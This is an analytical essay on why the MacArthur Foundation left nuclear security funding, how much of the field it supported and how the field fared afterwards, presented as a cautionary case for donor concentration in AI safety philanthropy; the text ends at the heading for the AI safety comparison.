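# MacArthur's exit from nuclear security funding as a warning for AI safety philanthropy

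## What MacArthur ended, and how much of the field it had funded

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, a private American grantmaker, was the largest donor to the nuclear security field in the late 2010s. The field consists of think tanks, universities and campaign groups that work to reduce the risks of nuclear weapons and materials. In February 2021 the foundation announced that it would leave the field entirely. People who worry about funding for AI safety, the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, cite this exit as a warning because AI safety also relies on a few donors. The warning depends on four premises, namely that one funder provided much of the nuclear field's money, that it left for reasons other than failed grants, that nobody replaced its money in time, and that AI safety has the same weakness. If all four hold, AI safety could quickly lose a large part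 of its income, however good its work, and should prepare for that now.

### What private money pays for

The United States government spends about $63.4 billion a year on nuclear forces, while private donors spend roughly $47 million on reducing nuclear danger, less than a thousandth as much. Both figures come from *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022) by Alexandra Toma, who ran the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors in this area.

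The private money funds work that governments have little reason to pay for. It supports analysts who are independent of defence ministries and weapons contractors, and the training of their successors. It also pays for unofficial talks between citizens of rival states, which matter most when their governments have stopped talking to each other. Diplomats call these talks "track 2" when only private experts attend and "track 1.5" when officials join them informally.

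Jerome Wiesner, a MacArthur board member who had advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on science, led the creation of the foundation's peace and security programme in 1984. Kennette Benedict, who later directed the programme, recalled in an interview with two colleagues, Platz and Schlater (*Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*), that few young people had entered the field after the Vietnam War and that thinking had narrowed to deterrence. So the foundation began by funding university fellowships and a research and writing programme open to journalists and activists. Wiesner hoped the newcomers would ask "rude questions".

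Nuclear funders' favourite example is the Nunn–Lugar programme. The breakup of the Soviet Union left thousands of warheads and large stocks of bomb material in states with little money to guard them. Under a 1991 law named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, the US Congress paid to secure and dismantle much of this arsenal.

Foundations had spent years paying for the contacts and ideas behind the Nunn-Lugar programme. In the 1980s MacArthur supported organisations and conferences that brought American and Soviet experts together. It also paid for American scientists and environmentalists to take measurements aboard a Soviet warship carrying cruise missiles. John Holdren, then a MacArthur board member and later President Obama's science adviser, doubted that anyone else would have funded the trip, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*.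 MacArthur backed four specialists, among them the future defence secretaries Ash Carter and William Perry, who wrote about "cooperative security", the idea that rival states should solve shared problems together instead of threatening each other. It also helped to fund gatherings for members of Congress, where its grantees presented the idea to Nunn and Lugar.

This history deserves some caution because it comes mostly from the foundation's own staff and board, and we can't know what would have happened in 1991 without the grants. Benedict also places the decisive gathering "around 1992", after Congress had already passed the law, so either the date is wrong or the meeting shaped a later stage of the programme. Still, it is plausible that if a donor spends years funding people and meetings with no obvious use, somebody will have a worked-out plan when a crisis arrives.

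### From the first grants to the last payment

For three decades MacArthur's nuclear grants were part of a wider programme on international peace and security. When the foundation decided to wind that programme down, it kept the nuclear work, as Inside Philanthropy reported in *Scary Stakes*. In December 2015 the board endorsed a successor called Nuclear Challenges. This was one of MacArthur's "Big Bets", which were large, time-limited programmes with an ambitious goal and a scheduled review.

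The goal was to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for a nuclear bomb, and to eliminate existing stockpiles. The MacArthur Foundation's launch announcement, *Nuclear Challenges*, put those stockpiles at nearly 2,000 tons worldwide.

MacArthur hired the consultancy ORS Impact to evaluate the programme while it ran. *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) counted 228 grants, worth $100.8 million, to 88 organisations between October 2014 and June 2020. The consultants delivered this review in September 2020. They could see no clear "line of sight" from the grants to the programme's goals, and MacArthur then used that phrase to explain its exit. The foundation made its decision at the end of that year and announced it in February 2021.

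The news reached the wider press in July, when Politico reported the exit and quoted Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, calling it "a big blow for the field". Two days later, John Tierney (2021) wrote "with considerable urgency" in *'A big blow'* to supporters of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, one of the larger recipients of MacArthur's nuclear funding.

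MacArthur did not stop paying at once. It set aside about $30 million for a final round that it called the capstone, and by the count in the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* it made 52 grants from this money. The MacArthur Foundation announced the first $21.3 million, for 28 organisations, in January 2022, and divided it as follows:

| Purpose | Amount |
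|---|---|
| Keeping six core organisations going | $9.6 million |
| Research to challenge nuclear deterrence theory | $4.2 million |
| Bringing new and more diverse people into the field | $2.7 million |
| Closing grants to earlier recipients | $2.6 million |
| Nuclear power, climate and security | $2.2 million |

The six core organisations included the Carnegie Endowment, the Stimson Center and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which published Yue's (2022) report on the award. The theory in the second row holds that the threat of nuclear retaliation keeps the peace, and MacArthur hoped something would eventually replace it. In August 2022, MacArthur announced a second batch of 14 grants worth just over $6 million (MacArthur Foundation, *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees*, 2022).

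So the capstone only partly softened MacArthur's exit. About 43% of the first batch went to the three lines on new people, deterrence theory and climate, and an organisation outside both those lines and the chosen core could expect a closing grant at best. The capstone's $30 million over three years also came to $10 million a year, down from an average of about $17 million under the Big Bet.

MacArthur made its last payments in 2023, the year often given as the date of its exit. According to Kalionzes and Schlater in *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, it made its final grant decisions in June 2022, and all projects were due to end by mid-2024. A grantee that heard the news in February 2021 therefore had about sixteen months in which MacArthur might still approve a new grant, and a little over three years before the last funded projects were due to end.

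### Adding up MacArthur's own totals

The MacArthur Foundation's summary page for its nuclear programme, *Nuclear Challenges*, lists $460 million over three decades, then $100 million from 2015 to 2020, then $30 million for the capstone, which add up to $590 million. Its retrospective gives a lower total of roughly $550 million, in nearly 2,000 grants since 1984.

The last two sums do not overlap. *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, in Inside Philanthropy, gives $130.2 million for Nuclear Challenges as a whole, which is the $100 million plus the $30 million. The first sum is less exact. When MacArthur launched the Big Bet, it counted just over 1,700 earlier grants worth $443 million, but that count included "Asia security", which need not be nuclear. Gienapp and colleagues also credited some 2014 and 2015 grants to the Big Bet although the older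 programme had made them, so those may be counted twice. Together, these two problems could explain the missing $40 million. The better figure for the whole history is $550 million, but the $100 million of the Big Bet years is the relevant one for what the field stood to lose.

### A third of the field, or half?

The grantmaker Longview, which considered entering the nuclear field because MacArthur was leaving it, wrote that MacArthur had represented "roughly half" of all philanthropic work there. The host of the podcast Hear This Idea repeated the claim in *Carl Robichaud on Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War*, saying that about half of the spending had gone. His guest, Robichaud, co-leads Longview's nuclear programme. Longview based its claim on two figures, and Toma's data give a much lower one.

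| Estimate | Field total | MacArthur's share | Implied MacArthur giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace and Security Funding Index for 2018, as quoted by Longview | $51.9 million | 54% | $28 million |
| ORS Impact, as quoted by Longview | $81 million | 45% | $36 million |
| Toma, yearly averages | $47 million | 32% | $15 million |

The two larger figures in the last column can't describe an ordinary year. MacArthur spent $100 million over the six years from 2015 to 2020, or about $17 million a year. At $36 million a year, the money would have run out in less than three years.

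Multi-year grants explain a good deal of this. In 2018 the MacArthur Foundation awarded Tierney's organisation $1,005,000 over three years. That averages $335,000 a year, but a database that records each grant in the year of the award shows the full amount in 2018 and nothing in 2019 or 2020. Other decisions probably also increased funding in the same period. In 2016 MacArthur and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the other big foundation in the field, jointly pledged up to $25 million over two years for securing nuclear materials, according to the Carnegie Corporation's *Eleven Grants to Support Nuclear Security*. In September 2017 MacArthur's board also endorsed spending more to protect arms control agreements, which it expected the Trump administration to damage.

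The totals for the whole field fluctuate in the same way. A question on the forecasting site Manifold, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues in 2025?*, lists yearly sums from the funders' online database: $45.9 million for 2016, $72.9 million for 2017, $83.7 million for 2018, $49.8 million for 2019 and $33.5 million for 2020. A forecasting question is a weak source, but if the numbers are even roughly right, the swings reflect when grants were awarded, since think tanks do not nearly double in size and then shrink by more than half within four years.

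Sources also differ on what they count as part of the field. Manifold gives $83.7 million for 2018 and Longview gives $51.9 million, though both figures are supposed to be the total from the same data project. For 2017, Manifold gives $72.9 million, while Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group counted $48.1 million of nuclear grants in the *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2019).

One likely cause is how money that passes through two donors was counted. The *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2016), by Foundation Center and the Peace and Security Funders Group, left grants from one listed foundation to another out of its totals to avoid counting the same dollar twice. This matters for nuclear security because the Ploughshares Fund both receives foundation money and makes its own grants. The index also counted a grant's full value under every issue it touched, so a partly nuclear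 project counted as wholly nuclear. Late reports from donors could also have raised the online totals.

ORS Impact's 45% has another bias, which pushes it upwards. Gienapp and colleagues took MacArthur's giving from the foundation's internal records and everyone else's from the index, which undercounts giving because it relies on donors to report their own grants and misses those who give anonymously. ORS Impact's charts stop at 2018, and $81 million is close to Manifold's total for that year, so the 45% very probably describes 2018 too. If so, Longview's two figures both measure the same unusual year and support each other less than they seem to.

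Toma's lower number is better supported. Her $15 million a year for MacArthur covers 2014 to 2020, and the Big Bet's $100.8 million spread over those seven calendar years comes to $14.4 million a year. Using the $17 million average instead gives MacArthur 36% of her $47 million field total, or 30% of the average of Manifold's totals for 2016 to 2020, which is about $57 million. The safe range is therefore 30% to 36%, or about a third of private funding over several years. "Half" is defensible only for 2018 and overstates what the field lost each year.

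A third is still a large share to come from one donor. Gienapp and colleagues cite a MacArthur analysis that found at least 17 funders giving $1 million or more a year between 2015 and 2018. MacArthur had been the largest funder since 2016, partly because others had already left. The Hewlett Foundation, for example, made its last nuclear grants in 2014, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015).

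Dependence on MacArthur also varied among grantees, which the average doesn't show. Toma mapped who funded whom and found a cluster of MacArthur grantees with few other major funders. She called the foundation a "keystone" of the field. Some better-known groups depended on it less. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that the Washington group received $400,000 a year from MacArthur, a quarter of its $1.6 million budget.

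## Why the foundation left

The warning's second premise is that a field's largest funder can leave even when its grantees are doing useful work. MacArthur praised its nuclear grantees as it left. It told Politico that several factors lay behind the decision but cited only one, that it had no "line of sight" to its goal. To judge the premise, we need to know what that goal was and how much the grants had achieved without reaching it.

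### A goal that depended on governments

Big Bets were one of three kinds of programme that the MacArthur Foundation ran from 2015, according to its *New Work*. The other two had no time limit. Enduring Commitments supported causes close to the foundation's identity, and Field Support covered broad areas of its work. Turning the nuclear work into a Big Bet therefore gave it a harder test and an end date.

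Gienapp and colleagues, the evaluators from ORS Impact, described how MacArthur expected its grants to lead to the goal:

1. Grants pay for policy research, briefings for officials and unofficial talks between rival states.
2. This work helps to produce a stable "nuclear regime" by 2025. The regime consists of the treaties, norms and habits through which states limit nuclear danger.
3. Once the regime is stable, states negotiate an agreement on bomb material by 2030.
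4. Under that agreement they stop making the material and eliminate their stockpiles.

Grantees could carry out only the first step themselves, and the rest depended on governments. The 2025 date rested on the assumption that a president friendly to arms control would win the 2020 American election and then need a full term to make enough progress. After Donald Trump's victory in 2016, MacArthur put more money into defending existing treaties but left its expected results largely unchanged.

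### What the evaluators found

ORS Impact started working with the programme in November 2017 and collected the evidence for its 2020 review between May 2019 and June 2020. Its consultants interviewed grantees, officials and outside experts, surveyed grantees and other funders, and studied grant reports and data on nuclear stockpiles. Contractors analysed what members of Congress said in public about nuclear issues and scored their legislative record over six Congresses. The evaluators admitted that they could not easily isolate the effect of MacArthur's money, so they looked for conclusions that several kinds of source supported. For some results on US weapons policy, their only evidence was a survey of grantees.

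One of the evaluators' clearest examples of success was the cancellation of a half-built plant in South Carolina that would have turned surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. Grantees had argued for years that the plant was risky and wasteful, and had proposed other ways to dispose of the plutonium. By 2014 its projected cost had risen from $1.5 billion to $30 billion. Congress allowed the energy secretary to stop construction in 2017, and the project closed in 2018. Officials confirmed to the evaluators that outside groups had shaped the debate, although the twentyfold rise in cost might have ended the project anyway.

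Grantees also helped persuade Congress to pay for research into submarine reactors that run on low-enriched uranium, which is much less useful for bombs. Congress provided $5 million a year from 2016 and $10 million in 2019. Japan's Atomic Energy Commission included some of a grantee's recommendations in a 2018 policy statement on the country's plutonium.

MacArthur had also funded 18 nuclear policy fellowships in congressional offices. In the 116th Congress, senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the Senate's 15 nuclear bills. The fellowships may not explain that share, because a senator who takes on a nuclear fellow probably cares about the subject already.

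These results were small relative to the goal. The world's stock of highly enriched uranium fell from about 1,370 tons in 2015 to 1,315 tons in 2019, while plutonium rose from 505 to 520 tons. The uncertainty in the uranium estimates is more than twice the apparent fall. The evaluators found no evidence that MacArthur's grants had changed these global totals. In its closing account of the programme, the foundation nevertheless credited grantees with contributing to "incremental decreases" in nuclear material around the world. The evaluation supports that claim only for a few countries.

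In the same years the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, a treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles and a treaty on surveillance flights. Gienapp and colleagues judged the nuclear regime "considerably weaker" than when the programme began. They saw no clear path to a stable regime by 2025 or to an agreement by 2030.

The evaluators thought the strategy, as well as the politics, might be partly to blame. The grants covered so many topics that the evaluators could not always tell how they were meant to work together. Several grantees had known little about the strategy or its goal when they received their money. The evaluators suggested closer coordination between grantees and more effort to build public pressure. They also recommended treating a stable regime as something that needs constant upkeep, rather than a result that a programme can achieve permanently. They offered this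 advice for "the next period of work", so they evidently had a continuing programme in mind.

The MacArthur Foundation later described the review as "one of several inputs" for its staff and board. It added that the evaluators had not set out to assess grantees' work in general, and that applying the findings that broadly would be a misuse of them.

The board made its decision at the end of 2020, but only after the foundation had a plan for the final $30 million, as Kalionzes and Schlater, two of the programme's senior staff, stress. The outlook improved a little a few weeks later, in January 2021, when Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, for five years. The evaluators had listed the treaty's possible loss among the dangers to the regime. The extension did not bring a ban on bomb material much closer, but it shows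 how much the programme's prospects depended on who was in the White House.

### Robichaud's explanation

Carl Robichaud worked at two research and advocacy organisations, then ran nuclear grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation, another leading funder, for more than a decade. He took a year off to travel with his family, and in September 2022 he joined Longview to help build a nuclear programme as MacArthur withdrew.

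On Hear This Idea, he called MacArthur's exit "a curious decision", since the foundation's own evaluators had found significant impact. In his view, the foundation closed the programme "because it didn't meet the framework that the board set", not because the work was failing. He thought big bets made sense for some causes but were a poor fit for nuclear policy, where success depends on so much that no foundation controls. He argued that the field needs donors whose commitment does not depend on seeing progress every year.

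He called MacArthur the most generous funder the cause had had, praised its staff for supporting grantees through the capstone, and said that in general they had "gone about things the right way". He objected to the test the board applied, but had little complaint about how the foundation left.

Robichaud was not a MacArthur insider, and his job at Longview gives him a reason to defend nuclear grants, since he has to convince donors that they work. But his account of the evaluation is accurate. Gienapp and colleagues reported real achievements and measured the programme against a goal that its grantees had little power to achieve.

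### The value of slowing a decline

Robichaud also explained why a board may undervalue this kind of work. A funder can easily take credit for starting something new or speeding up a good trend. But if the world is getting more dangerous and the grants only slow that trend, the board sees that things got worse during the programme.

Suppose an index of nuclear risk is at 10 when a programme begins and 14 when the board reviews it, and would have reached 17 without the grants. The board sees a rise of 4 points, but the counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grants, is a reduction of 3 points. Nobody can observe the 17, however. If experts put that number anywhere from 14 to 20, the benefit is anywhere from zero to 6 points, and the board can't tell whether the programme was valuable or useless.

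Matthew Bunn, who directs a Harvard nuclear programme that got more than half its funding from MacArthur, told Politico that without the groups MacArthur funded, the Senate might not have ratified New START in 2010. He may be right, but we can't check how the Senate would have voted without them.

The same reasoning could excuse a programme that achieved nothing, because its funder can always say that things would have been worse without it. The best check is to trace particular decisions and ask the officials who made them what influenced them, as ORS Impact did for the plutonium plant and for Japan. This is slow and leaves plenty of room for doubt. According to a Wilson Center summary of an oral history with Robichaud, he thinks nuclear grants are hard to evaluate because they affect policy indirectly.

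Still, the evaluators credited grantees with slowing the decline. They called a gain "palliative" if it softened a decline, "stabilizing" if it stopped one and "transformative" if it reversed one. Palliative gains included keeping unofficial talks with Russia going when official ones had stopped. One grantee defended the grants that supported the Iran deal (the JCPOA) by saying "a slow death of the JCPOA is better than a quick death".

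However, a world without bomb material required transformative change, and the evaluators thought that palliative success was unlikely to lead there. In the example above, even a board that knew for certain about the 3 points would have found no path to its goal. This makes the choice of goal a better explanation of the exit than the difficulty of measurement. When the host asked Robichaud whether the lack of concrete results was the problem, he called it only "part of the story".

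### Why not choose another goal?

Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, found the decision puzzling. In the association's response, he asked why the board, if it could not reach its goal, didn't adjust the goal and fund nuclear work with a clear path to results. Kimball wrote that MacArthur had hoped to eliminate the material by 2025, but the strategy set 2025 for a stable regime and 2030 for an agreement. Those dates make his question harder to answer, because the board gave up about ten years before the later one.

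MacArthur relaxed its aims only for its last grants. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who managed the closing phase, wrote that this capstone placed less weight on "discrete policy outcomes" and more on helping the field to advance. So the foundation could support the field without tying every grant to a global agreement, but it chose to do so for only three years.

Michael Krepon, a veteran arms control analyst, objected to the idea of solving the problem by a deadline. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, he wrote, "Big, important problems resist eradication," and argued that they need steady management instead. He pointed out that MacArthur was not short of money, since its assets had grown with the stock market. He blamed new leadership and changing fashions in philanthropy for the exit, and complained that the foundation was turning to homelessness, which would also persist.

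Krepon is too generous to the field when he counts every year without a nuclear war as a success for MacArthur's grants. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and MacArthur's nuclear programme began only in 1984, so a useless programme would have had the same record. His case for steady management is stronger and matches the evaluators' advice that a stable regime needs constant upkeep.

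Krepon and Kimball had both benefited from MacArthur's money, which is a reason to discount their protests a little. But two former MacArthur executives also objected. Robert Gallucci, a former president of the foundation, called the exit "unwise and profoundly regrettable" in Politico. Mitchel Wallerstein, who had run its international grants for five years, commented under Krepon's article that he agreed the decision was shortsighted.

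The foundation's leadership had changed. John Palfrey was a fairly new president, and Emma Belcher, who had directed the nuclear programme, had left to run the Ploughshares Fund. Without its director, the programme plausibly had less influence when the board chose its priorities, but these changes are only circumstantial evidence of the board's reasoning.

### Time limits and lost confidence

MacArthur's main defence is that its Big Bets were always supposed to end. Valerie Chang, the managing director responsible for the nuclear programme, made this point in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. The foundation listed closing dates for all four Big Bets: 2023 for the nuclear programme, 2024 for work against corruption in Nigeria, 2025 for criminal justice and 2026 for climate. The nuclear exit therefore followed partly from a general rule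 that also applied to other fields.

But the time limit explains only why this programme ended. Neither it nor the missing line of sight to one very ambitious goal explains why MacArthur left the field altogether. The foundation said it would develop new work on "similar or other persistent challenges" as the Big Bets closed, so it could have started another nuclear programme with a more modest goal. It could also have made nuclear security one of its lasting commitments, like its fellowships and its funding for Chicago, which Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* reported would continue.

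Ward Wilson, the head of RealistRevolt, a small organisation that campaigns against nuclear weapons, offered a more damaging explanation. In *Why nuclear arms control is dead*, an opinion piece in The Hill, he suggested that MacArthur had "perhaps" lost faith in limiting nuclear weapons step by step. He listed seven other foundations that had evidently reached the same conclusion. If he is right, MacArthur left because it thought the field's main method had failed, which casts doubt on the second premise.

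Wilson offered no evidence from inside MacArthur, and his reading is doubtful for at least one other funder, the Hewlett Foundation. ORS Impact's evaluation of Hewlett's nuclear programme describes the programme as time-limited from the start. MacArthur's final grants are mixed evidence for his reading. The foundation funded research to challenge deterrence theory, which suggests some impatience with established thinking, but the largest share of the first batch of grants went to keeping six established organisations going.

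It is too generous to say that MacArthur left for reasons other than failure, because its programme had no clear path to its 2025 target and may have had flaws in its design. The record does support the weaker claim that bad work by grantees did not drive the exit, and that is enough for the warning to AI safety funders. A think tank could help stop a plutonium plant and still lose its largest donor because the world's nuclear powers had not agreed to give up their bomb material.

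## What happened to the field after the money stopped

Other donors did not quickly replace MacArthur's money. If they had, its exit would have been a nuisance for grantees and a weak warning to anyone else. The most dramatic statements about the damage are predictions, because they date from 2021 and 2022, when MacArthur was still funding the field. In June 2022, for example, Toma had "very high confidence" that the exit would cause a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain".

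### What grantees lost

In a July 2021 letter to supporters of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Tierney wrote that the Center would lose its largest grant, worth $335,000 a year. That was about 28% of its yearly budget of about $1.2 million. He did not yet know whether the Center would receive any capstone money.

By February 2024 Tierney sounded calmer. "We're very stable in our operations," he told Inside Philanthropy, though he still hoped MacArthur would reconsider. Neither statement is a good measure of how hard those years were, because he had reason to sound alarmed when asking for donations and steady when talking to the press. The Center was still publishing analysis and hosting interns in November 2026.

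Rachel Bronson, then head of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, told Inside Philanthropy that the wind-down "will prove and is proving disruptive", but gave no figures. The *Bulletin* was one of the core organisations that MacArthur had protected with capstone money, so groups outside that core presumably had a harder time.

The best evidence comes from the capstone evaluation that the MacArthur Foundation published in November 2024. The evaluators held 62 interviews between December 2022 and July 2024, about half of them with grantees. By their count, ten core or "anchor" organisations, up from six in the first batch of grants, had shared $12.8 million in flexible support. All ten had tried to raise other money, and nearly half had found some, though the evaluators did not report how much. Most were anxious but hopeful about the future, while a couple thought their organisation or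 the whole field was in crisis.

The evaluators rated this part of the capstone "good progress", the top mark on their scale. That rating is generous, since more than half of the organisations had found no replacement money.

A few grantees also said that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. The capstone had put $5.5 million into bringing in new people, so some of that money probably recruited people the field then couldn't keep. The grantees' comments are the closest thing to evidence for Toma's brain drain, but they are only a few people's observations and include no count of jobs lost.

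Neither the evaluators nor Inside Philanthropy named an organisation that had closed because of the exit, but both did their interviews too early to know whether any would. The last MacArthur projects ended in mid-2024, just as the evaluators finished, so the evaluators could not have seen an organisation run out of money in 2025.

Grantees had few complaints about how MacArthur handled its departure. They valued multi-year grants they could spend as they liked, and Bronson was grateful for three years to prepare. MacArthur's staff were more critical. They concluded that a foundation should plan the end of a programme from the start and be clear with grantees about it.

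### The replacement that fell through

In 2022 a replacement funder seemed to be emerging. Longview, which advises wealthy donors and makes grants with their money, started its nuclear programme with a $1.6 million grant to the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington research group. Most of the grant was for work on policies that make a conflict less likely to escalate into nuclear war. The programme had no fixed budget, but Longview expected to be able to grant $10 million if its staff found enough good projects.

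Toma took this to mean $10 million a year. Since MacArthur's $15 million a year would end after 2023, she forecast that the field's funding would fall by only $5 million, from $47 million to $42 million. In the same report, she praised Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for understanding the importance of political power.

Longview's plan depended on about $10 million a year for nuclear work from Bankman-Fried's foundation, the FTX Future Fund. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the money never came.

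Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker, did not replace the lost funding. In April 2022 it had recommended $500,000 over two years for Robichaud's nuclear grantmaking, according to its *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking*, but it then raised its standard for new grants and concentrated on AI safety and biosecurity. Longview was left with about $500,000 to allocate to nuclear policy in 2023, according to an appeal for donations to its nuclear fund, which is a less reliable source than audited accounts.

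Replacing Toma's $10 million with $500,000 raises the shortfall to $14.5 million a year, almost three times her forecast, and lowers the field's total to $32.5 million. Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, told 80,000 Hours in an interview that he expected about $32 million a year. He seems to have subtracted MacArthur's share from the old average, as we did, so his number is a projection rather than a count of actual grants.

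The Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and Longview were correlated funders, meaning donors likely to cut their giving at the same time because their wealth, advisers or priorities are linked. All three were part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it will do the most good. Longview relied on the other two for money, so it could not replace their funding.

Of the two larger donors, the Future Fund dropped out because it lost its money, while Open Philanthropy still had money but preferred other causes. FTX's collapse may have strengthened that preference, because it also left AI safety and biosecurity groups short of money. A nuclear think tank that counted the three donors as independent sources of rescue funding would have badly overestimated its financial security.

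The field also had fewer traditional foundations to turn to. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a count by Mitchel Wallerstein, the former MacArthur executive who later regretted the foundation's exit. He found 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and only 25 in 1994. The Ford and W. Alton Jones foundations left in the following decade. Many organisations then turned to governments, but government funding shrank as well.

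International security covers more than nuclear weapons, and public fear of nuclear war was intense in 1984, so these numbers may exaggerate the long decline. They still suggest that the field would have struggled to find donors in the 2020s even if MacArthur had stayed.

### New money from 2025

The first organised attempt to rebuild came in April 2025, when Carnegie Corporation launched a consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge, the peacebuilding organisation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. They promised up to $10.2 million over two years, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). In Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025), Robichaud said he hoped that people might look back on this as the time when the field "was revitalized".

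The pledge comes to about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give. Carnegie, already a major nuclear funder, promised up to $4 million of the total.

The consortium made its first awards in January 2026, about eighteen months after the last MacArthur projects ended. It received nearly 500 applications and chose 12 projects, worth $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the value of the proposals that the consortium considered promising at over $68 million, so the consortium could fund about 8% of that amount. This shows that the field had far more ideas than money, though it doesn't prove that the applicants were in trouble, since organisations will apply for whatever money is on offer.

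Carnegie also made grants outside the consortium. It gave $3.2 million to seven organisations in October 2025, as listed in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). Three months later it announced another $8.2 million for twenty organisations in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026). The second sum overlaps with the consortium's awards, because it includes Carnegie's contributions to eight of the twelve projects. Counting each dollar once gives this result:

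| Announced | Source of the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Carnegie | $3.2 million |
| January 2026 | Carnegie, outside the consortium | $5.2 million |
| January 2026 | Carnegie, through the consortium | $3.0 million |
| January 2026 | Other donors, through the consortium | $2.5 million |

The total of $13.9 million is close to the $15 million a year that MacArthur once gave, but $11.4 million of it is Carnegie's. Carnegie has averaged only about $4 million a year since 1983, before adjusting for inflation, so it may have increased its giving. Two rounds of grants in four months can't establish a yearly rate, though. The $2.5 million from other donors is the best measure here of what the consortium added, and it equals a sixth of MacArthur's yearly giving. The field has also become dependent on a new lead funder. (Carnegie has since changed its name, according to the Andrew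 Carnegie Foundation's *International Program Call for Proposals* (2026).)

Some of this money went to organisations that MacArthur had supported. The Arms Control Association, which had lost $400,000 a year, won $500,000 with two partners to develop safety recommendations for using AI in nuclear operations. Harvard, where Matthew Bunn's programme is based, received $600,000 for nuclear policy research.

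But a project grant is a poor substitute for the flexible money that MacArthur gave its core grantees, which could pay for rent, salaries or a sudden change of plan. The consortium's second round, which opened in April 2026, limits overhead to 15% of a grant. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) also says that general capacity-building is unlikely to win support without a defined path to lower risk. This requirement resembles MacArthur's demand for a line of sight, but a single project can meet it much more easily than a plan to rid the world of bomb material could.

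Other donors remain. The Ploughshares Fund gave $3.8 million to 68 grantees in 2024, according to Impala's database entry *PLOUGHSHARES FUND INC*. Ploughshares passes on money from other foundations, so adding this figure to the other sums could count some of the money twice. The Skoll Foundation told Inside Philanthropy in 2024 that it had no plans to change its nuclear work. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, said he was confident that his foundation would work on peace and security again, with a different strategy.

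No total for the whole field in 2024 or 2025 was found by December 2026, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains. The latest total, listed by Manifold, is $27.2 million for 2021. MacArthur had not finished paying by then, and yearly totals vary so much with the timing of awards that one low year means little. The premise still holds on timing, because the main replacement failed in 2022 and the consortium awarded nothing until 2026.

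### Is $15 million too little to matter?

One objection is that philanthropy is a tiny part of what the world spends on preventing nuclear war. A rough estimate puts all such spending, including by governments, at probably $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with an average of about $4 billion. At that average, losing all $47 million of philanthropy would remove about 1.2% of the total, and losing MacArthur's $15 million would remove about 0.4%. The range is a guess, but even at its lower end MacArthur's share would be only 1.5%.

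This is a good argument against assuming that the next private dollar became far more valuable when MacArthur left. If government money can do the same work, the loss hardly matters. But much of it is work that governments rarely fund, such as independent criticism of their own policy. Toma argued that governments pursue narrow security interests and need an outside check. The Nunn–Lugar programme also suggests that small private grants can affect how governments spend much larger sums.

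Government expertise may be shrinking too. The Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* warned that layoffs at the Department of Energy and a planned reorganisation of the State Department would weaken official work on arms control. The association welcomed the consortium partly for that reason.

### A chance to start again?

Several funders saw an opportunity in MacArthur's exit. Longview thought it was a good time to refocus the field on the most important goals, and Ruhl said a few million dollars could now help steer it. According to Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy*, Longview thought the field was fragmented, with too many separate goals for its reduced funding. Toma thought some organisations should merge or close. She complained that funders sometimes keep a favourite grantee on "philanthropic life-support", with enough money to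 survive but too little to do its job well.

The field shows some signs of renewal. The consortium's members now compare applications and share the cost of projects, and their first grants include work on nuclear weapons in space and on computer models of escalation. But new donors had their own priorities and would probably have funded some of these subjects anyway. Funders who hope to reshape a field also have a reason to see its crisis as an opportunity.

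The capstone evaluators found less renewal, and thought parts of the old field were declining before new parts had properly started. Deterrence theory had not fundamentally changed, which is unsurprising after two years of research, and the same people had led the field for decades. If the newest recruits really were the first to leave, the cuts made the field harder to renew.

Nobody has shown that MacArthur's exit changed a policy. The New START treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor under negotiation, but the weaker field isn't necessarily to blame. In June 2022, when MacArthur was still making grants, Toma already saw no prospect of a successor because Russia had invaded Ukraine.

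## Whether AI safety is exposed in the same way

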